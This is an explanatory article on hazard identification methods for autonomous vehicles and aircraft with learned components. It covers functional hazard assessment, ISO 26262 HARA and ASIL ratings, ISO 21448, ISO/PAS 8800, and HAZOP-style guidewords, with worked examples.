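Their safety argument depends heavily on the list of failure conditions. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each part of a program to a requirement and look for parts that have no purpose. They can't do this with a neural network, so under this argument they must identify every failure condition and write a requirement against each one, either for the network's software or for the systems that use its output. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete for a real-world system.

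### NASA's criticisms of the method

Mbaye and colleagues consider FHA adequate for conventional aircraft but doubt that it is for more autonomous ones. Much of their criticism concerns the list of functions. ARP4761A specifies the table's required columns and gives examples, but it contains little guidance on finding the functions, managing a complicated assessment or accounting for interactions between systems. Another standard, SAE 926, gives much more detail on how to draw a system as a diagram of connected functions before analysing it.

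Without such help, the list can depend on who writes it. Mbaye and colleagues say this often happens, but they cite earlier work rather than an experiment of their own, so their paper doesn't show how large the differences are. The risk is probably smaller for an airliner, whose functions resemble those of its predecessors. Concepts such as tilt-rotor air taxis and firefighting drones have fewer predecessors, and few people have safety expertise with them.

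An autonomous aircraft also needs functions for whatever its pilot used to do without being told to. If a pilot fails to recognise severe weather, investigators may call it human error, and the remedy is training and qualification. Without a pilot, the same failure is a design problem. A pilot who lands manually also notices a vehicle ahead on the runway or standing water on one side, but the function "provide lateral steering" covers neither. Unless an analyst adds functions for detecting these hazards, the table will have no row for the loss of that detection.

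The list also depends on the mission. A drone watching the flames at a wildfire would need different functions and different coordination with other aircraft than one delivering supplies there. Severity depends on the location. When a drone with nobody on board crashes, the main danger is to people on the ground and in other aircraft, so losing it over a city can be far worse than over empty land. Traditional FHA accounts for different environments through qualitative judgement. Mbaye and colleagues think this may not be enough when an aircraft's safety depends on staying inside a controlled operating domain, because leaving that domain could change the severity considerably.

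The runway system has this problem too. Paul and colleagues suggest that automatic landing could serve as a backup when pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. If the steering failed then, nobody could take over, whereas an alert crew might on a routine flight. The same failure condition could therefore have different severities, and an analyst would see this only by asking when the aircraft would use the function.

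NASA's remaining objection is that hazards can arise without any failure, from disturbances or from interactions between people, software and surroundings. Including all of these makes the analysis much larger, and at the concept stage the team often lacks the operational details it needs. Mbaye and colleagues propose using recorded data and simulation in FHA, partly because most existing hazard analysis software organises what the analyst types in but doesn't help find hazards.

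### European guidance and the unpublished standard

EASA keeps FHA at the start of the process and adds to the steps that follow. Under the second issue of its concept paper, applicants still assess functional hazards in the context of the intended operation and set safety objectives in proportion to them. They then have to address what machine learning introduces:

- Applicants define performance metrics that also say something about reliability, and use them to make a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode will occur.
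- They analyse what happens when inputs fall outside the operating domain, and provide monitoring, alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe.
- They list the sources of uncertainty and separate those that more data could reduce from those, such as sensor noise, that it could not.

The last distinction would matter for the runway network's night errors. If the errors came from gaps in the training data, more images might help. If the camera captured too little light, the designers would need a different sensor or a ban on night landings. EASA also acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probabilities in machine learning with those in safety analysis is difficult and needs further work.

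The guidance would also rule out the runway system for now. EASA will initially accept a learned component only if it contains no items at level A or B, because EASA has little operational experience with the guidance and lacks ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. Designers can sometimes assign redundant parts a lower level than the function they jointly support, but EASA doesn't allow this reduction for items within a learned component. An early FHA can therefore show that a concept has no route to approval, before the team spends anything on data.

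EASA is still preparing binding rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. As of September, it had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the first proposal limits the criticality of AI systems at first and prevents safety-related ones from continuing to learn in service. It also requires a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone applies to use AI. However, Werner and colleagues point out that EASA's framework sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them.

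The aviation industry is writing a standard for developing and assuring learned systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. EUROCAE, the European standards body involved, released a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by their joint committee, gave June 2026 as the publication target. The standard missed that target, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companion documents on use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027.

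ED-324 therefore can't yet give applicants a settled procedure for assessing the safety of a learned component. In the meantime, EASA allows them to use ARP4761 and its companion standard on aircraft development, ARP4754B, "with adaptation", so each applicant has to work out and justify much of the adaptation.

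## How does the automotive method work, and what does it miss?

Car makers identify hazards using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which resembles aviation's functional hazard assessment. Aviation analysts base the assurance level on how bad the effect would be, while a HARA team also considers how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone and whether anyone could react in time to prevent the harm.

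Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is part of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means protection against faults in electronics and software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places it in the concept phase, after the item definition and before the first safety requirements. The team needs to know the vehicle's functions but not the technology behind them. When the US Federal Transit Administration applied the method to automated city buses, its analysts assumed that sensors would detect the surroundings, without choosing between cameras and radar.

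### From a malfunction to a safety goal

Suppose the item is a system that drives a car on motorways. One of its functions is to slow the car when traffic requires it, and one possible malfunction is to brake hard unnecessarily. The team combines each malfunction with operating modes and driving situations, because a malfunction can hurt people only in some situations. Sudden braking on an empty road may do no harm, but on a busy motorway the car behind may crash into the braking car.

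The team states the hazard for the whole vehicle, as in "the car brakes hard without a reason". Engineers call a hazard combined with a driving situation a hazardous event, and they rate each event on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
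| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (not used) | High probability | (not used) |

A higher number always means more danger, so C3 is the worst rating for controllability. Exposure measures how likely the car is to be in a given situation, such as on a busy motorway, and not how often it will brake by mistake. A team can therefore use HARA for a learned component before anyone has built it or can estimate its error rate.

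The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development process must be, from A (the least strict) to D (the strictest). Events marked QM need only ordinary quality management.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
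| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

You can reproduce the whole table by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

For the motorway example, a high-speed rear-end collision could kill, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives high-speed driving on a divided highway that rating because it takes up more than 10 percent of operating time. If the driver behind is too close to stop, controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, so the event needs level D.

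Now suppose the company restricts the system to a few quiet roads, where another vehicle is seldom close behind. The crash would be just as severe and just as hard to avoid, but the exposure would fall. The event needs level C at E3, level B at E2, and only level A at E1. A hazard that could kill can even be rated QM if the situation is rare and people can easily control the outcome. Becker and colleagues stress that a low level doesn't make such a hazard any less severe.

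The surroundings also affect severity. Unintended hard braking on a city bus could injure standing passengers even with no vehicle behind, as happened in Tallinn when a bus driver braked for a robot.

The team must ignore any safety mechanisms that the designers plan to add, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms have to be. The team may assume that other systems work if they are sufficiently independent. An unintended swerve can therefore get a lower rating if the brakes cause it than if the steering does, because the driver can still steer when the brakes are at fault. If the item is the entire driving system of a driverless car, few other systems remain that could help.

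Finally, the team turns the hazard into a safety goal, such as "prevent hard braking when nothing requires it". The goal takes the strictest level of any event it covers, and engineers derive requirements for parts of the system from it. Goals can conflict, because a car that brakes less readily for doubtful objects will also brake too late for some real ones. Experts interviewed for the Federal Transit Administration's study described this problem for buses, which take longer to stop than cars. A bus may have to detect objects earlier, which would cause more false alarms.

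### How the description of a situation changes its rating

The exposure rating depends on how finely the analysts divide driving into scenes. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, warn that a very detailed scene is less probable than a general one, so it gets a lower exposure rating and a lower integrity level.

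Suppose a car spends 40 percent of its operating time on motorways. If analysts treat motorway driving as a single situation, it rates E4, and unintended braking gets level D. If they split it into eight equally common situations by weather, light and traffic, each takes up 5 percent of the time, which is below the 10 percent needed for E4. The hazard then gets level C at most, although neither the car nor its use has changed. Choosing the strictest of the eight ratings doesn't correct this, because all eight are too low.

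Learned systems make this a difficult choice. The runway network in the General Electric study made much larger errors at night than by day, and a team that expected something similar from a car's camera would have good reason to list night driving separately. But the separate entry would have a lower exposure rating, so the team could ask for less rigour in the conditions where the model is weakest. One solution is to rate the hazard for motorway driving as a whole, and consider narrower conditions such as night only when searching for causes and testing.

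Becker and colleagues used four variables: speed, road type, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. They reduced the 96 possible combinations to 48 scenarios. Industry guidance can also make ratings more consistent. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and example results, but only for collision hazards from motion-control systems in passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes.

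### When there is no driver to react

ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability of the people involved, mostly the driver in an ordinary car, to avoid harm by reacting in time. How much a driver can contribute depends on the level of driving automation, which is rated from 0 to 5 on a scale separate from EASA's levels for aviation. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver monitors the road. At level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the system handles its own emergencies within a limited operating domain, and at level 5 it has no such limits.

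Becker and colleagues rated the same five hazards of a lane-centring system at each level. They considered level 2 twice, once with an attentive driver and once with a driver who had stopped paying attention:

| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, attentive | Level 2, inattentive | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little steering correction | B | B | D | D | D |
| Too much steering correction | D | D | D | D | D |
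| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | B | D | D | D |
| Faulty handover between driver and system | B | B | D | D | D, if a person can take over |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D | D |

Four of the five hazards go from B to D when the driver stops paying attention, with no change to the technology. In one study the researchers cite, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning. In others, drivers needed about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds.

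For levels 4 and 5, where some vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262, so they assumed C3 throughout. This assumption is cautious, but it uses only the last column of the integrity table, and every hazard in this study was rated D. A team can't use such ratings to prioritize hazards.

C3 may also be too pessimistic for some events. The standard's definition of controllability includes reactions by passengers and people near the vehicle, such as a following driver braking or a pedestrian stepping back. Analysts could rate these reactions for a driverless car too, though it would be hard to justify relying on a pedestrian who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

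Drivers also prevent harm before any malfunction occurs, and the controllability rating doesn't record this. Staff at US transit agencies told the Federal Transit Administration that bus drivers regularly check the interior mirror. A driver may brake harder in an emergency if everyone is seated than if people are standing. The agencies had no universal policy on how hard to brake, so this judgement, like a pilot's unwritten tasks, would be easy to leave out of the item definition.

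### Harm without a malfunction

HARA's second weakness is that it starts from malfunctions. Part 3 of ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes the system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing has gone wrong. The companion standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards from nominal performance. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe.

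ISO 21448 includes the example of a car whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The driver behind faces the same unintended hard braking as before, but no part has failed. The recognition software isn't accurate enough to tell this sign from a car.

A HARA team might still have listed the hazard. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or as unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent, and the designers did not intend the car to brake for the sign. "The car brakes hard without a reason" is the same vehicle-level hazard whatever the cause. On this reading, HARA misses less at the preliminary stage than later, when engineers look for causes and choose remedies. Backup hardware, for example, doesn't help if both copies of the software misread the sign.

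The gap is more serious when the car does exactly what its designers specified but the specification is unsafe. If a cruise control is designed to follow the car in front too closely, a search for malfunctions will miss the hazard because the system is working as specified. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, argue that a team working only on functional safety will miss hazards from performance limits and foreseeable misuse.

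ISO 21448 keeps the overall HARA procedure but widens what counts as a source of danger. Its definition of a hazard replaces "malfunctioning behaviour" with "hazardous behaviour". The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range.

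A functional insufficiency does nothing until a triggering condition activates it. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position on a bend. The recognition software then gives a wrong output, the car brakes, and harm follows if another car is close behind and its driver can't stop. Starship's account of the Tallinn collision has the same structure, with the lighting, the advertisement and the alignment of the signals as triggering conditions. (A pavement robot is probably outside the standard's scope, which is limited to series-production road vehicles.)

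The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Direct misuse helps to cause the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver turns on a motorway system in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. ISO treats this as a possible triggering condition. Indirect misuse reduces controllability or makes an accident more severe, but doesn't cause the dangerous behaviour. For example, a driver who falls asleep while supervising a level 2 system can't correct the car if it steers badly. The scope excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

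Several weaknesses may have to coincide before anyone is hurt. ISO describes a level 2 motorway system with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Harm occurs only if some condition makes the car choose a wrong path, the driver isn't watching, and another condition keeps the camera from noticing. An analyst who considered each problem separately could judge each one acceptable.

### Known and unknown scenarios

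ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the system behaves safely and the team knows it | Area 2: the team knows that the system can behave dangerously |
| Unknown | Area 4: safe, but nobody has considered it | Area 3: dangerous, and nobody has considered it |

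Developers aim to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They shrink area 2 by improving the system, restricting its use or handing control to a person. Starship restricted its robots' use when it decided to route them away from the junction. Developers shrink area 3 by discovering its scenarios, which then move into area 2 until someone deals with them.

Preliminary hazard identification is the first attempt to move scenarios out of area 3. Since no team can show that its list is complete, developers following the standard set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a stated distance, and later collect evidence that the system meets it. If the criterion were one accident per million kilometres, they would need about three million accident-free kilometres to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher. Every change to the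 model could weaken that evidence.

A scenario's area also depends on the system. A low sun behind a pedestrian may be hazardous for a car that relies on a camera but harmless for one with radar. A concept team can list the low sun as a potential triggering condition, but it can't tell whether the scenario is hazardous until it knows more about the design.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 26262 also requires developers to specify software safety requirements and verify individual software units against them, which is hard to do for a learned model with no written specification (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends the two older standards for such components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that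 ISO can issue before a full standard is ready.

The document concentrates on machine learning. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components. Much of it concerns datasets, including their safety analysis, content requirements, verification and maintenance. Other chapters deal with testing, safety arguments, monitoring on the road and retraining.

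Not every learned component needs all three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The paper leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. A model that recognises pedestrians would need ISO 21448 as well.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds little to the first search for vehicle-level hazards, because its work on the model starts from requirements that other analyses have already produced. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive requirements for the AI system from sources that include the safety requirements already assigned to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and insufficiencies found in operation.

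*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this dependence. It argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates and other measurable targets for the AI component, and that the older standards don't do this for level 3 systems. In the motorway example, HARA yields the goal "prevent hard braking when nothing requires it" at level D, but no limit on how often the camera model may mistake a sign for a car.

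All three documents are under revision. As of early December 2026, their status was:

| Document | Current edition | Work on the next edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Drafts of some parts at ballot since 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Working draft since July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026; a series of full standards, ISO 8800, has begun |

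The drafts at ballot include Parts 5 and 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which cover hardware and supporting processes respectively. The Part 8 draft still excludes nominal performance from its scope, so the division of work with ISO 21448 will probably continue. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's project page, shows that the title of Part 3, which contains HARA, will change from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still about functional insufficiencies. The first two parts of the new ISO 8800 series will cover vocabulary and general requirements.

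### How one slow vehicle produced 21,000 scenarios

ISO 26262 requires a systematic search for hazards but gives limited guidance on how to conduct it. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, reports that the techniques the standard suggests, such as brainstorming, checklists and field studies, haven't been particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider. A team can instead use a computer to generate the combinations, as Bagschik and colleagues did for a very simple driverless vehicle.

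Their vehicle shields road workers on German motorways. It drives itself along the hard shoulder behind a leading vehicle, with nobody on board, at no more than 10 kilometres per hour. It has four modes. In manual mode a person drives it, in safe halt it stops or stands still, in follow mode it keeps a gap of about 100 metres, and in coupled mode it stays very close to the leading vehicle while passing slip roads.

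The researchers used the item definition to draw a diagram of the vehicle's skills and how they depend on each other. For example, choosing which object to react to depends on perceiving objects and the edges of the hard shoulder. They applied guidewords to these skills and found 37 malfunctions of 16 functions. They then described scenes by attributes including the road markings, the weather, any object on the hard shoulder and the vehicle's speed. Most attributes had only two or three values. The weather, for example, was either inside or outside the permitted conditions. The attributes and their values gave 145 scenes.

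A database combined the malfunctions and scenes into 5,328 events per mode, which is 37 × 144, so it apparently left out one scene. After the database had filtered the events, experts judged the rest:

| Mode | Generated | Relevant after filtering | Judged hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
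| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

In one of the hazardous events, the vehicle is in follow mode at 10 kilometres per hour and doesn't treat a person or animal on the hard shoulder as relevant. Graubohm and colleagues cite the total of more than 21,000 events to show what happens when a team follows ISO 26262 closely. The experts had far fewer to assess, because the database first removed 93 percent of them. Many of the removed events were impossible. Half of the events in each automated mode had the vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, which it can do only with a human driver, and others had it overlook an object in a scene with no object.

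The filter also removed every event that combined two malfunctions, or a malfunction with conditions outside the operating domain. Bagschik and colleagues took this rule from ISO 26262, which considers single failures. The rule fits learned systems poorly because a camera model is most likely to overlook a person in bad weather, and the filter would discard that event if the weather was outside the vehicle's permitted range.

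The 750 hazardous events represented far fewer than 750 different hazards, partly because some details of a scene don't affect the outcome. Bagschik and colleagues give the example of road width, which doesn't affect how the vehicle accelerates, although the database created separate events for each width. Merging such events would shorten the list, but it is difficult to prove that merging hasn't removed a hazardous event.

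The main reason, according to Graubohm and colleagues, is that many malfunctions look the same from outside the car. If a car drifts into oncoming traffic, it may have detected the lane inaccurately, misjudged its own position, planned a bad path or received a faulty steering signal. A malfunction-based list repeats the drift for each cause and each scene. In the lane-centring study, Becker and colleagues likewise found 113 malfunctions that could lead to a hazard, but only five vehicle-level hazards after combining these results with those of a second method.

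The repetition would grow quickly for a car in a city, which has more functions and far more situations than a slow vehicle on a hard shoulder. A longer list wouldn't necessarily be more complete. Bagschik and colleagues knew of no measure of completeness and had not yet compared their results with hazards that a team of experts had found independently. Graubohm and colleagues avoid much of the repetition by starting from deviations in the vehicle's outward behaviour, so a drift into the opposite lane appears only once in each scenario, whatever caused it.

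## How can hazards be found from outwardly visible behaviour alone?

Analysts of the unmanned road-works vehicle generated more than 21,000 events because they combined internal malfunctions with scenes. They could instead have ignored the malfunctions and asked how the vehicle's movements might differ from what they should be. Such black-box analysis needs a description of the correct behaviour and a set of prompts for imagining departures from it. Most of these prompts come from HAZOP, the hazard and operability study.

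### HAZOP and its guidewords

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the early 1970s to examine the flow of materials through a plant. A team from different disciplines picks a part of the plant (such as a valve), one of its properties (such as flow) and a guideword (such as "more"). Together these suggest a deviation, in this case too much flow through the valve. The team then discusses the deviation's possible causes, its consequences and any existing protection.

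IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, divides a study into four phases. In the definition phase, the team agrees on the scope, the objectives and each member's role. During preparation, it collects documents and chooses the guidewords. In the examination sessions, it tries every guideword on every property, working either property by property or guideword by guideword. Finally, it records the results, signs them off and follows up the actions.

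The method carries over easily to functions. The table below applies the usual guidewords to one function of a delivery robot, "stop at the kerb while the signal is red":

| Guideword | General meaning | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention is achieved | The robot doesn't stop |
| More | Too much of something | It brakes so hard that it tips over |
| Less | Too little of something | It brakes weakly and rolls off the kerb |
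| As well as | Something extra happens | It stops but also swings across the pavement |
| Part of | Only some of the intention is achieved | It slows down but keeps moving |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | It speeds up |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | It turns round and drives away |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | It stops well short of the kerb and blocks the pavement |
| Late | Too late by the clock | It stops in the road |
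| Before, after | Steps happen in the wrong order | It crosses first and then waits |

An analyst can fill in the last column without knowing how the robot will detect the signal.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applied guidewords to robots that work close to people. One was a motorised walking frame that helps patients in elderly care centres to stand up, walk and sit down. Guiochet took the properties from a written description of each task, including the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guideword "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. The task has nine conditions, and six guidewords apply to each, so the analyst had 54 deviations to consider for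 this task alone.

Many deviations are harmless. Another condition for standing up is that the battery has enough charge to finish the task. If the charge is too low and the robot starts anyway, it may stop halfway and the patient may lose balance. If the battery is full but the robot registers it as low, the robot doesn't start, which confuses the patient but injures nobody.

Different deviations can also lead to the same hazard. In three robot projects, Guiochet's analysts considered 1,694, 993 and 2,520 deviations of tasks and of messages between robots and people, and identified 21, 16 and 28 hazards respectively. Guiochet doesn't see this repetition as a problem, because the aim is to find each hazard, by whatever route, and each study took less than half a month of one person's work.

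Guiochet is more concerned that the study depends so much on the people who run it. They have to choose the properties, and no systematic procedure exists for adapting the guidewords to a new field. If they use too many, the study becomes unmanageable, and if they use too few, they miss hazards.

### Guidewords for perception, planning and action

Automated driving needed such an adaptation, because "too much flow" has no obvious meaning for a car that has to recognise a pedestrian. Bagschik and colleagues wrote separate guidewords for each kind of skill in their road-works vehicle:

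- For perception: no, nonexistent, erroneous, too large and too small. The vehicle might perceive an object that doesn't exist, or judge a real one to be too small.
- For planning: not relevant, relevant but not considered, conflicting, and physically not possible. The vehicle might plan a turn that is too sharp for it to make.
- For action: absent, wrong, unattended, too large and too small. The vehicle might brake too weakly.

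Hawkins recommends starting with these words and adding others where necessary. He notes that little guidance exists on how to interpret guidewords for automated driving.

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) returned to the original chemical-industry list and reinterpreted it for learned perception. "No" became a failure to identify something relevant in the scene, and "other than" became a wrong classification, as when a Tesla displayed the moon as an amber traffic light. They dropped "before" and "after" and added "intermittent", for an object that the system identifies, loses and identifies again.

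They took the new word from experience. Before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, its software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Each time, it discarded her movement history, so at one point it predicted she would travel along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. The software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Molloy and McDermid class this identification as "late".

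These perception guidewords are of limited use in preliminary work. Molloy and McDermid assume that analysts already know the vehicle's hazards and are looking for their causes. They think their method is most valuable once designers have chosen the sensors and the type of model. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies guidewords further inside the learned system. A team without a design can apply only the action guidewords, and only to the vehicle as a whole. "Intermittent" is still useful at that level, because a car that repeatedly applies and releases its brakes is dangerous whatever its software has recognised.

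### Deviations in place of malfunctions

Graubohm and colleagues built their method on this outer layer. For each operational scenario, they first describe the behaviour that an observer outside the vehicle should see. They then introduce departures from it, and experts judge whether each one could hurt somebody. A car on a road can only change its speed or its direction, so they need just six basic deviations:

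| | Required but absent | Present but improper |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | The car doesn't speed up when it should | The car speeds up when it shouldn't |
| Deceleration | The car doesn't slow down when it should | The car slows down when it shouldn't |
| Course | The car doesn't change direction when it should | The car changes direction when it shouldn't |

Analysts have fewer entries to examine if they list deviations instead of malfunctions. Let *M* be the set of malfunctions, *D* the set of deviations and *S* the set of scenes, and let vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. Combining every malfunction with every scene gives |M × S| = |M| · |S| entries, while using deviations gives |D × S| = |D| · |S|.

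The road-works vehicle had 37 malfunctions and 108 relevant scenes, which give 37 × 108 = 3,996 combinations for each operating mode. Graubohm and colleagues found that each of the 37 malfunctions could be described by one of the six deviations. The same scenes would therefore need only 6 × 108 = 648 combinations, about 16 percent as many.

The saving grows with the complexity of the vehicle. Suppose a city car has 200 possible malfunctions and 5,000 scenes. At one minute per entry, the malfunction list, with a million entries, would take about 16,700 hours to work through, while the deviation list, with 30,000, would take 500. But the deviation list still grows with the number of scenes, and 500 hours is a long time for a team of experts. Graubohm and colleagues accept that a systematically generated set of scenarios is too large to examine by hand, even for a single type of road. They recommend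 starting with a few important scenarios and covering the rest later in development.

The list shrinks because many faults produce the same movement. For the car that drifts into the opposite lane, Graubohm and colleagues give nine:

- inaccurate lane detection
- inaccurate localisation on the map
- a badly planned position or path
- poor tracking of a correct path
- an inaccurate estimate of the car's own motion
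- wrong acceleration or brake signals at a wheel
- wrong steering signals
- faulty operation of the steering, brakes or drive
- defects in the wheels or actuators

A car can hurt an oncoming driver only through what it does on the road. If nine different faults produce the same movement in the same scenario, the driver faces the same danger from each, so the analysts have one hazard with nine possible causes.

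This argument works only if the movements are the same. Graubohm and colleagues warn that a car may hit an obstacle because it brakes too little or because it doesn't brake at all, and they treat these as different hazardous scenarios. The six basic deviations don't separate the two, but HAZOP's "no", "less" and "late" do, so it makes sense to refine the deviations with these guidewords. The cause may also affect what happens next. A car that drifts because of a wrong map can still steer back if another sensor reveals the error, but one with a broken steering actuator can't. This difference affects the choice of remedy more than the list of hazards.

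The merging creates extra work later in the project, because analysts who derive hazards from deviations have to work out afterwards which functions are involved. When they derive a hazard from a malfunction, they know the function from the start.

### The occluded pedestrian

Graubohm and colleagues tried the method in UNICARagil, a German research project in which eight universities set out to build four driverless city cars. The cars share one driving function, so a single hazard analysis could serve all four. Their wheels can turn by up to 90 degrees, so a car can suddenly move sideways without first turning its body. The analysts took this into account because it widens the range of physically possible movements.

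In one scenario, a car is driving along a two-lane city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction and crosses the neighbouring lane towards the centre line. The car should slow down because the pedestrian's next move is uncertain. When the pedestrian stops at the centre line to let it pass, the car should move as far from the centre line as its lane allows and drive past slowly.

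The analysts adapted the six basic deviations to this scenario and obtained five. The results were as follows:

| Deviation | Hazard identified |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't adjust its speed | Collision with the pedestrian |
| The car doesn't adjust its position in the lane | None listed |
| The car accelerates | Collision with the pedestrian |
| The car brakes rapidly | Injury to the car's passengers |
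| The car changes course | Collision with the pedestrian on one side, or with roadside infrastructure on the other |

The five deviations led to five hazardous scenarios, three for the pedestrian and two for the passengers. The list is short enough to discuss in one meeting, and it includes a danger to the passengers that a team focused on the pedestrian might have missed.

The example also shows how much the hazards found depend on the experts and the scenario. Graubohm and colleagues don't explain why they listed no hazard for a car that fails to move over. Such a car would pass closer to the pedestrian, who might take another step, so other analysts could reasonably have listed one. The scenario also has no vehicle behind the car, so the analysts wouldn't see that rapid braking could cause a rear-end collision. Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that experts may misjudge or omit hazards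 in a manual review. They compared the two methods' procedures and number of entries, but didn't test whether both find the same hazards in the same vehicle.

### The robot and the object in its path

The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues looks for hazards in the system's decisions. Stage 2 begins once the domain model and operating scenarios from Stage 1 are complete. The analysts fix the start and end of each scenario and break it into steps. Some steps are understanding points, where the system needs the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is there an obstacle in the planned path?" Others are decision points, where it has to choose what to do, such as whether to slow down.

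The analysts then work out which steps involve people or things in the surroundings, including those unrelated to the task. *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, a paper on mobile robots, argues that conventional methods don't help analysts find these "non-mission interactions" and proposes separate guidewords for them.

At each decision point, the analysts list the options and combine them with the real state of the world and with what the system believes about it. The guidance gives the example of a robot in a building that may have an object in its path:

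| Object in the path? | Robot believes there is one? | Robot's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
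| Yes | No | Change path | Treated as not possible |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

Two real states, two beliefs and four options make 16 combinations. The guidance prints these nine as an extract, which leaves out the case where the robot wrongly believes an object is present. If the robot then stops suddenly for no visible reason, someone walking behind may fall over it.

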